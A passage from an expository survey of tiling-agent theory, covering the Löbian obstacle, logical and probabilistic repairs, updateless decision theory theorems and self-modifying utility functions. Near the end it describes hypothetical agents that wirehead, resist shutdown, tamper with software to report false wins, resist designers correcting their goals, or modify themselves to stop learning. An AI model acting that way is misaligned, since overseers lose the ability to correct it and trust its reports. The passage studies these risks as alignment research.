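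This makes it harder for a parent to trust a successor. Suppose one component of the successor suggests actions and another checks them, and the parent trusts only the checker. If the checker requires proofs, the worst the first component can do is withhold a good proof, and then the successor does nothing. But if the checker uses expected values, the first component can withhold the fact that the coin landed tails, and the checker will approve a bad bet.

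Yudkowsky and Herreshoff solve this by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which they admit is a hack. This version therefore has little bearing on agents that act under uncertainty. Their formalism also can't represent prior probabilities, because setting a quantity to 0.7 before an observation and to 1 afterward would imply that 0.7 = 1.

Using a utility function only to check whether an action meets a threshold is also strange. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that needs an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds an action that guarantees 10¹⁶. Its rule would allow it to take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60%, and destroy 10¹⁶ units of utility with probability 10%, because the expected utility would be 0.3 × 10¹⁶ − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵.

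Yudkowsky and Herreshoff see a little more promise in a "meliorizer", an agent that keeps a current plan and switches when it finds a better one. But a meliorizer with the goal of saving humanity from an asteroid might start with the plan of doing nothing, find a plan to save 1,000 people and then shut down, and carry it out. They also leave open how a probabilistic agent should choose its actions. The 2013 paper therefore establishes least about the agents that most resemble ordinary utility maximisers.

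### Repairs within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle. The first uses an endless sequence of systems, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Each system has axioms stating that the next is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, so every agent in the sequence can approve a successor. But the simplest version is inconsistent. S₁ has the same axioms as S₀ with every subscript raised by one, so S₀ can prove that its own proofs have counterparts in S₁. Since S₀ also has axioms stating that S₁ is sound, it can prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

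The repair adds a condition to each axiom. The axioms of Sₙ now state that the next system is sound unless the number *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Sₙ can prove that *n* does not code such a proof, and then rely on the next system as before. But S₀ can't prove that no number codes such a proof, so it can't carry its own proofs over to S₁ in general. The repair makes the sequence consistent, but S₀ can also prove that the consistency of ZF would create a problem for S₀ itself. From this it derives that ZF is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians think is false.

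Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids the false theorem by asking for less. In this sequence, which came out of work with Paul Christiano, each system proves only that the next is consistent:

Tₙ = PA + (if *n* does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent)

PA is Peano arithmetic and ZFC is ZF with one more standard axiom. If ZFC is consistent, everything these systems prove is true.

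Consistency is enough if the goal is never to let something happen and a finite calculation can settle whether it has happened by any given time. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". Suppose the successor's system proved that some action would never lead to the world's destruction, and this was false. Then the world would be destroyed by some particular time, and the system could prove this by calculation, contradicting its earlier proof. So if the system is consistent, its proofs that an action meets such a goal are correct. Fallenstein also shows that from some point in the sequence onward, all the systems are equally strong on one standard measure, so the successors do not keep getting weaker by that measure.

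More complicated goals are harder. The goal "every order eventually ships" requires that for each order there is a time by which it ships. According to Łełyk and Walsh, there are endless sequences of systems in which each system proves that the next is right about all statements of this form, and every system is in fact right about them. The goal "every warehouse eventually stops shipping late for good" is more complicated, because it requires that for each warehouse there is a date after which no order is ever late. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no such sequence exists for statements of this form, at least if a computer program can list the systems in it.

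A fully sound system proves only true statements, whatever their form. So this result implies that in any endless sequence a program can list, if each system proves that the next is fully sound, some of the systems must prove falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could have used a falsehood other than the inconsistency of ZF in the first repair, but they couldn't have avoided falsehoods altogether.

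Their second repair, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the system can prove almost nothing about. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose an agent may take an action only if it proves that the world will be safe for the next κ steps, where κ is in fact 10. Its successor takes over one step later and acts only if it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps. The parent can't rely on this proof in full, but it can conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, or nine. If the parent has also shown that the step before the handover is safe, it has the ten safe steps its criterion requires, counted from its own starting point. The successor can approve its own successor by the same reasoning,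 and no agent in the chain needs a stronger proof system than the one after it.

The new axiom introduces no contradictions. When κ is 0, the axiom makes no claim, so everything the system proves is true in that case. This is what the axiom asserts when κ is 1, so everything the system proves is true in that case too, and so on for every larger number. As a result, the system proves no falsehoods about arithmetic, but it also can't prove that κ is greater than 0. This may be why it is hard to say what κ would represent to an agent that really held these beliefs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer both repairs as technical evidence that agents can tile without their trust falling below a fixed minimum, not as ways for a real AI to reason.

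Later work showed that some proof-based agents can do better in favourable environments. Soares builds on a result by Fallenstein and Soares about environments in which an agent can prove certain convenient properties, and simplifies the conditions for constructing a tiling meliorizer, which still acts on proofs.

### Weaver's approach

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a proof system could have a property that would remove part of the difficulty. Whenever the system proves that it can prove of each number *n* that *n* has some feature, it would also prove that every number has the feature. Weaver shows that no consistent system can have this property. Take the feature of not coding a proof that 0 = 1. If a number doesn't code such a proof, the system can prove this by checking. If a number does code one, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that the number has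 the feature. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system proves that it can prove the feature of each number. With the proposed property, it would then prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent system.

Weaver therefore keeps the limits on proof and changes what permits an agent to act. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In Weaver's system, the agent can always infer from a sentence that it is assertible, but has no general axiom for inferring a sentence from its assertibility. The system also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because "this sentence is not assertible" would otherwise cause problems. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible.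 Weaver then adds a rule that if a sentence permits an action, the claim that it is assertible permits the same action. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can conclude that the sentence is assertible and act immediately.

This works well if the assistant only looks for proofs, and Weaver suggests that a parent could restrict its successor to this role. Successors that act for themselves are much harder to handle. Weaver's solution gives each agent in the line a different criterion. One agent must prove that it is assertible that it is assertible (and so on, κ₁ times) that the goal will be achieved, and the next must prove the same with one repetition fewer. All the agents use the same proof system. But since the line never ends, the number of repetitions has to decrease forever, which no sequence of ordinary whole numbers can do. Weaver thinks some oddity of this kind is probably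 unavoidable unless the problem changes. As in the 2013 paper, the goal is something the agents either achieve or fail to achieve.

### The procrastination paradox

Agents can approve their successors forever without achieving their goal. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some time. Each day a different agent can either press it or leave it to the next day's agent, and each agent trusts its successor's proofs. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will press it. It concludes that someone will press the button in either case, so it leaves the button to tomorrow's agent. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

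A system whose theorems are all true can't prove that someone will press the button if nobody ever will, so agents in this position must be using an unsound system. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recreates the same problem with probabilities instead of proofs, using a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that someone presses the button on day *i* or later. The agent on day *i* must press the button if *p*ᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it.

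Suppose *p*ᵢ were less than 1. Then *p*ᵢ₊₁ would also be less than 1, because pressing the button on day *i* + 1 or later counts as pressing it on day *i* or later. The agent on day *i* would therefore have to press it, making *p*ᵢ equal to 1, which contradicts the assumption. So *p*ᵢ is 1 on every day, no agent ever has to press the button, and the device's answers are consistent with each other even if nobody ever presses it.

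Commenters on the post disagree about how much this matters. If there is a last agent, it will press the button because it has no successor to leave it to. Fallenstein suggested considering only utility functions on which very late actions make very little difference, which might also remove the problem. According to one comment, a person would see immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a model of reasoning that doesn't capture this is incomplete. A later comment admits that paradoxes about infinite time are hard to take seriously. The literal paradox probably won't affect real AI systems, which will presumably have finitely many successors. But it shows that every agent can pass on a goal perfectly without any of them achieving it, so a proof that a goal tiles is not a proof that anyone will achieve it.

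### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also apply to agents that have beliefs instead of proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions under which it does. The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs. It believes whatever follows from its beliefs. It believes every theorem of the logic that describes it. When it believes something, it also believes that it believes it (positive introspection). The standard logics of knowledge and belief include all of these except the first, which Ahrenbach argues any model of a human-like reasoner should allow. They also assume that a rational agent never believes a contradiction, or that whatever it knows is true. By Löb's theorem, either assumption is inconsistent with the four conditions.

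Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection. This is plausible for people, who don't always know what they believe, and it may be plausible for neural networks too. But an agent that acts on formal proofs can't drop it. The agent can always check a proof mechanically, so whenever its system proves a statement, the system also proves that the statement is provable, which was step 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem.

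Dropping positive introspection also isn't enough to make the logic of knowledge safe. Ahrenbach's logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Together these lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent *does* know it. The proof does not use positive introspection, so dropping that condition does not block the contradiction.

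The logic of belief avoids this contradiction because it doesn't assume that the agent's beliefs are true. But a parent needs to believe something very close to that to rely on a successor that reasons as it does. If the parent believes in general that its own beliefs are true, a similar sentence about belief produces a contradiction again. A parent that only wanted to think its successor *probably* right would need a weaker belief.

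## Theorems about agents that reason with probabilities

People and neural networks act on beliefs that fall well short of proof, so they may escape the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues published proofs for some simple cases in 2025, and their theorems use utility in a way that the main theorems about proof-based agents do not.

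### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability it gives to φ. One counterpart of Löb's theorem would be:

If the agent can prove "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", then it can prove φ.

Let φ be the sentence 0 = 1. The agent can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability of at least 0.99. It also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is at most 0.01. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the agent can prove "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1". If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1, so the counterpart can't hold for any consistent agent of this kind.

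A proof system can't copy this argument, because it would first have to prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

The original proof of Löb's theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities at its second step, where the system proves that it has proved L. The corresponding step would require an agent to always know its own probabilities exactly, which is impossible if it can consider sentences such as "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 80%". If it knew that it gave the sentence 70%, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it nearly 100%. The agent can know its probabilities only to within some margin, and any margin, however small, blocks the proof.

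This removes a reason for distrust but does not justify trust. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about an early theory of this kind, warns that the Löbian obstacle is not resolved until someone has a version of the theory that a computer could run and has worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### Trust in one's own later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that a computer could in principle run. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it computes for longer. Each probability can be treated as a price, so if a sentence has a probability of 0.7, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true costs 70 cents. A logical inductor is defined by the condition that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking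 only a limited amount. If the prices kept repeating a mistake that an efficient calculation could find, some trader could profit from it forever, so such mistakes must eventually disappear.

If a logical inductor starts from Peano arithmetic, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day *n* that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases. The same holds for stronger systems such as ZFC, if they are consistent. The inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, but a parent may not need that certainty. In Fallenstein's example, a successor with the goal of never destroying the world needed only a consistent proof system. A parent that could act on high probabilities might approve such a successor without the countdown of ever weaker systems,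 if it knew roughly how long the successor's proofs would be.

The inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

Suppose a logical inductor currently assigns a conjecture a probability of 30%. If it conditions on the assumption that it will later assign the conjecture a probability above 95%, its probability for the conjecture rises to at least about 95%.

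The formula can't be exactly right. Consider the sentence "the inductor's later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Assuming the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so under that assumption the inductor should now give it a probability near 0. The actual theorem avoids this by blurring the threshold slightly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

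These results are about an agent's beliefs and don't involve a goal or utility function. An agent could trust its later self's beliefs completely while disliking what its later self will want. The results also concern the same reasoning process after more thought, not a new program that the agent has written. They hold only in the long run. We could replace all the inductor's beliefs on day 23 with nonsense, and it would still count as a logical inductor.

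One attempt to get from trusted beliefs to tiling has to add a lot. It uses an agent that chooses between two actions each day by consulting a logical inductor's estimates of utility. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually sees no advantage in handing its next few choices to any other efficient program. But the theorem covers only programs whose actions the agent can work out in advance, and the Vingean principle is that we should not rely on such predictions. The agent's utility function is also explicit in a very strong sense, since it is a formula that takes the complete sequence of the agent's actions and returns a number.

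### Provers with limited resources

Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to real theorem provers, which have limited time and memory. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, and let φ[*k*] be a statement that mentions *k*. If a system can prove □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for all large *k*, then for all large enough *k* it has a proof of φ[*k*] that is at most *k* symbols long. According to the published version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), the result applies to systems such as formal verification software.

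Critch's theorem can be used to show that some programs cooperate with copies of themselves. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that the opponent will cooperate. When it meets a copy of itself, each copy's decision depends on the other's. If there is a short proof that they cooperate, they will find it and cooperate, so the condition of the theorem holds. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists for large enough *k*, and both copies cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the same result from weaker assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs.

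The theorem makes it harder for a parent agent to trust its successor. If the parent had a general proof that the successor's proofs were correct at every large length *k*, it could prove the successor's conclusions itself, including the wrong ones. The parent could instead check every proof up to one particular length, but then it would already have done the successor's work.

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch suspects that similar effects could appear in reasoning systems other than formal logic. This remains possible, because Armstrong's argument rules out only the most direct counterpart for probabilities. Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results look strong enough without it, but he still expects Löbian reasoning to matter for cooperation. A related theorem, Payor's lemma, may work better for cooperation because, according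 to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, it is much easier to extend to probabilities.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some critics think the obstacle is unlikely to affect real systems. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without a formal theory of self-trust. Programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for every program, and a self-modifying agent could restrict itself to changes that are easy to check. If the warehouse program replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, it can prove that the two give the same results without having to determine whether its new version will reason well.

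*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the limits on verifying that a proposed modification improves an agent, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. The critics can answer that an agent doesn't need to adopt such programs.

Defenders of the research reply that the sorting routine is an easy case because the parent knows what the new code should do. The first agent in a long line can't check the design of the millionth, which will use ideas that neither the first agent nor its programmers understand. The first agent would have to argue that each agent builds only safe successors because each reasons correctly about the next, but Löb's theorem blocks this argument for agents that act on proofs.

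The defenders agree that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but they doubt that it is reliable enough to support very many self-modifications. They expect that a computer emulation of a person's brain that set out to make a billion small improvements to itself would either end up with different values (or stop working), or realise how much confidence each change requires and make far fewer of them. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its values, it would have a 99.9% chance of getting through a thousand changes unharmed, but a billion changes would do damage about a thousand times. Formal proof was the only way the defenders knew to reach the required confidence.

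*SGM* (2025) describes a statistical alternative, in which a system has a single error budget, say 5%, for its whole series of changes. Before testing a proposed change, the system allots part of the budget to that test, and the parts never add up to more than 5%. The probability that it ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%, however many changes it considers. If it divided the budget equally among a billion changes, each test could have an error rate of only one in 20 billion. With standard statistical bounds, such a test needs only about eight times as much data as one with a 5% error rate to detect an improvement of the same size.

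This answers the worry about numbers well, at least where the system can test each change on representative data. It answers the worry about distant successors much less well, because the guarantee in *SGM* compares each candidate with the current version on a fixed objective without comparing the further changes that either version would go on to make. *The Self-Improvement Problem* adds that a system's true performance can fall if its tests measure only a proxy for the real objective, even when nothing has modified its goals.

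A more modest defence of the theoretical work is that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs are accurate". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced much of the early research on tiling, argued similarly in a reply published by the funder Open Philanthropy. It conceded that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, but expected any general AI to face problems where it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. On this view, the obstacle was useful mainly because it made one such problem precise.

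### Updateless agents and the two buttons

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions to maximise expected utility, rather than on the basis of proofs. In their formalism, some actions modify the agent by replacing its responses to certain observations with specified new ones. Each of these actions has a twin that looks identical from outside but leaves those responses unchanged. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the twin is to make the same movements without rewiring anything.

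Suppose the warehouse program can rewrite its response to a jammed printer when it starts up each morning. To find its *effective policy*, we replace the rewriting action with its twin and put the new response to a jam directly into the policy. The resulting policy has the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. The formalism assumes that modifications always work and never undo each other in an endless loop.

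The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. The standard motivation is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads.

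An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the agent would have wanted to rewrite its response to heads. It failed to tile because its probabilities changed, even though it valued money the same way before and after the flip. A shared utility function is therefore not enough for tiling. A UDT agent evaluates paying and refusing with its original probabilities, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite its response.

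The simpler version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately:

π\*(*o*) = argmaxₐ E_p(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

Here π\*(*o*) is the agent's response to observation *o*, *p* is its original probability distribution, and *u* is utility. The formula selects the action *a* with the highest expected utility, supposing the agent responds to *o* with *a*. UDT 1.1 instead selects the best complete policy.

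These can give different results. Suppose we ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, then ask again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice.

UDT 1.0 has to consider one press at a time. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the other press being red, whichever button it presses now. Pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so red looks better if *q* is more than two-thirds. At *q* = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. If the agent reasons this way both times, it presses red twice and gets $5, when it could have had $10 by pressing green twice.

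An agent in this position has a good reason to modify itself, because it would get $10 for certain if it could press green the first time and force its second response to be green. Any theorem showing that UDT 1.0 tiles has to exclude cases like this.

### The three theorems

The theorem for UDT 1.1 requires only *policy fairness*, which says that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour. For example, an environment may punish the agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Under this assumption, a policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as the effective policy that achieves the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

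The fairness assumption is strong because it excludes environments that respond to how an agent thinks as well as to what it does. Bostrom describes an agent that adopts honesty as a final value because potential partners can inspect its motives. That agent's environment is unfair in this sense, and so is one in which developers examine a network's internal workings before deciding whether to deploy it.

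Demski and colleagues find this first theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one enormous calculation. No earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one, and no realistic agent could plan its response to everything in advance.

The second theorem, about UDT 1.0, keeps policy fairness and adds *policy coordination*. Under this condition, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent must judge each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own. The two-button example violates this when *q* = 0.8, because always pressing green is better than always pressing red, but the agent judges each green press to be worse. The theorem follows quickly once such cases are excluded, and Demski and colleagues object to their own result for that reason. The agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that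 its decisions are good, rather than from knowledge of how it makes them.

The third theorem is also about UDT 1.0, and it replaces policy coordination with a more detailed account of how the agent thinks about its other decisions. It has five assumptions:

1. A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response does not itself modify the agent (limited self-modification).
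2. Modifying is worth the same as performing the harmless twin, given that the agent already has the new response (fine-grained fairness).
3. Suppose the agent works out the best pair of responses to two observations. If it knows only that its second response will be whatever this calculation recommends, it must still expect at least as much utility as the best pair would bring (faith in joint argmax).
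4. The agent is certain that choosing the second response by itself would give the same result as choosing the best pair (action coordination).
5. The agent is certain that it will choose its second response by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will select (knowledge of decision procedure).

We can follow the proof with the two buttons. Before its first press, the agent can choose to press green and force its second response to be green. By assumption 2, this is worth $10, the same as pressing green when the second response is already green. By assumption 3, the agent expects at least $10 if it presses green now and its second response is whatever the search for the best pair recommends. By assumption 4, it is certain that choosing the second response separately would produce the same recommendation, and by assumption 5, it is certain that it will choose this response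 separately. So pressing green without any modification is already worth $10, and forcing the second response adds nothing. At *q* = 0.8, assumption 4 fails because the agent would press red if it considered the second press by itself.

An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, requires a stronger form of coordination in which learning one response never changes the best choice of another. The two buttons always violate this requirement, because the best first press is green if the second is green and red if the second is red. The main version can cover the buttons if the agent's expectations are right.

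The third theorem comes much closer to satisfying the Vingean principle. The agent knows the rule it will use to make its later decision, so it can trust that decision without having to predict the result.

### Where utility comes in

In these theorems, *u* is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. The agent needs expectations about *u* but no component that stores it, and the proofs never require a parent to find *u* in a successor's code. The third proof makes little use of numbers. Each step either compares two options or replaces one description of an option with another that the agent considers equivalent. A suitable ranking of options would probably be enough, although whether such a ranking amounts to a utility function is a separate question.

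The third proof requires the *same* *u* at both decisions. Assumption 5 says that the agent will make its second choice by maximising *u* under *p*, the utility and probabilities it is using now. The chat assistant puts honesty first in medical answers but not in comments on poems. Suppose that, while answering a medical question, it can force its later comments on poems to be honest. By its values at that moment, honest comments are worth 10 and flattering ones 0, and it expects to flatter otherwise. It therefore strictly prefers the modification, and the theorem doesn't apply because assumption 5 is false.

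The modifications also never change *u*, only responses. This formalism would represent a parent rewriting its successor's stored utility function only as a change to a number of responses, all of which the parent would evaluate by its own *u*. The first two theorems allow changes to many responses at once, but the third allows only one.

These theorems give up proof, but they rely more heavily on utility maximisation than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did in 2013, at least in requiring a single ranking. The agents in the main 2013 results had to achieve *G*, but they could otherwise have a variety of aims and drop them. An agent in the third theorem must base every decision on one *u*, and it must know that it does.

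The reading is wrong about how the agent holds its goal. In 2013, *G* had to be a sentence that the parent could find in its successor's program. The 2025 theorems have no such requirement, so they could in principle apply to a neural network with no readable goal, provided it chose by one ranking and knew that it did. The theorems don't explain how to check whether a given network meets these conditions. They also require more certainty than the word "probabilistic" suggests, since assumptions 4 and 5 both assign probability 1 to claims about the agent's own decisions.

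The shared *u* and *p* also limit how far the theorems apply to trust between different agents. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help explain when people can justifiably trust an AI system, but a person and an AI system will usually differ in both values and beliefs.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification obviously severe. They expect they can weaken these restrictions, though probably not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can't observe in finite time all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The results also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for making sense of this is not computationally feasible.

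They also criticise faith in joint argmax, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it must estimate that action's *value* as accurately as if it had. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

They would like to base a better theorem on logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that acted on those beliefs would behave more or less arbitrarily, so UDT has to let the agent learn from its later thinking without losing the stability that made UDT tile.

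A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates what Demski and colleagues are looking for. Omega now uses a coin of unknown bias and lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if its probability of heads is less than 10/11. But if Omega considers what the agent would do across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and treat the coin as fair. They want an agent that applies this distinction to its own thinking, and uses what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet have one.

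*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a preliminary note from June 2026, instead allows the agent to make mistakes. It first shows that errors don't grow as they pass through the proof. If the agent's faith in its later choice is too low by ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. Errors in the two certainty assumptions add to this total in a similar way. The note then considers a type of learning agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly, and argues that its average error shrinks to zero. Its average preference for self-modification then also shrinks to zero, although it may still sometimes want to modify itself.

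This requires a further assumption about how the agent's decisions are connected. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent's other response is favourable and 0.2 if it is unfavourable, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing A goes with the unfavourable response and choosing B with the favourable one, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. To avoid this, the note assumes that the two responses are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption because the same program makes both decisions.

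The note describes two ways to do without independence. One is a weaker condition that the agent can check for itself, but then it may settle for less than the best available outcome. The other is for the agent to commit to keep trying every combination of responses, at an ever lower rate. This requires no irreversible modifications, because fine-grained fairness lets the agent try the new response directly. But an agent that faces a decision only once can't learn this way.

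In either case, a modification still changes only one response, and the modified agent keeps using the same utility estimates. A successor with its own estimates would need a different argument, which the note leaves as an open problem.

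## Theorems about agents that can rewrite their own utility function

The modifications in the UDT theorems change an agent's responses but not its utility function *u*. Everitt and colleagues let the agent replace *u*. In one of their examples, a program plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The designers want it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The new function gives it a perfect score however badly it plays.

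Whether a capable agent would use the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating it and prove a theorem about each.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

At each step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function to use at the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing its present function again. A utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a discount factor γ:

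value = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, scoring 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the maximum. Suppose the chess program expects to average 0.5 a step if it keeps its current function, which is worth 5. If it switches to the function that always returns 1, it will make pointless moves, so switching is worth 10 by the new function and 0 by the old one.

A *hedonistic* agent maximises the second of the two formulas in the discussion of the timing problem, scoring each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. It compares 10 with 5 and switches. The theorem about hedonistic agents is that always choosing the constant function is an optimal policy for them, whatever they were originally designed to do. In the worst case, the resulting agent acts only to keep itself running and could be hard to shut down.

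An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even after a modification. It expects to keep playing decent chess either way, so it values both options at 5. According to the theorem about ignorant agents, a modification never changes the value they calculate, so they are indifferent to modifying themselves and may do so by accident, with terrible results. An agent designed on the assumption that its actions affect only the outside world would typically reason like this.

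A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that the modified agent will choose the later actions, so it compares 0 with 5 and leaves its function unchanged. The theorem about realistic agents is that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts also chooses optimally by the original function in every situation the agent actually reaches.

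| Agent | Scores later steps by | Expects later choices from | Value of switching | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later function | either policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present function | its modified policy | 0 | 5 |

The theorems about ignorant and realistic agents assume *modification independence*, which means that an agent's utility and its beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on which modifications it has made. Like policy fairness in the UDT theorems, this assumption excludes environments that react to the agent's code. It also excludes utility functions that designers have tried to make safe by adding a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty could prevent useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices, and a realistic agent doesn't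 need it.

The theorem about realistic agents makes Omohundro's argument precise but gives it little independent support. Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the original utility function, which such an agent maximises by definition. The definition also includes the assumption that an agent judges the future by its present standards, which Southan and colleagues found missing from the informal argument. The theorem does show that repeated handovers from one successor to the next introduce no further problems.

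The realistic agent is also safe only in a narrow sense. It won't replace its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess software to make it report wins that never happened. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. And if it is supposed to learn its values by gradually updating its utility function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because each update would make it pursue something other than what it values now.

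### The role of ties

Hibbard (2011) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. If an agent always picks the best combination of action and next policy, changing to another policy can't be strictly better than keeping its own. For the change to be strictly better, the other policy would have to do strictly better after some observation, but the agent's own policy already picks the best combination after every observation.

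Hibbard's proof shows that no modification is strictly better than staying the same. Hibbard then assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, reasoning that it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort, so the agent never changes itself when the options tie. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and let the agent break ties in any way. They show that *all* optimal policies for a realistic agent make only harmless modifications, whereas Hibbard's result establishes only that one optimal policy makes none.

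The difference matters because an ignorant agent is indifferent to every modification. Hibbard's statement therefore holds for ignorant agents too, even though they may damage themselves. Their utility functions also tile, because indifference is enough for tiling.

### Agents that choose slightly badly

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to a realistic agent whose choices fall short of optimal by at most a small amount *e*. They find that the shortfall can grow exponentially as the agent modifies itself. At step *t*, the agent may be losing as much as

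min( *e* / γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

of the value then available to it.

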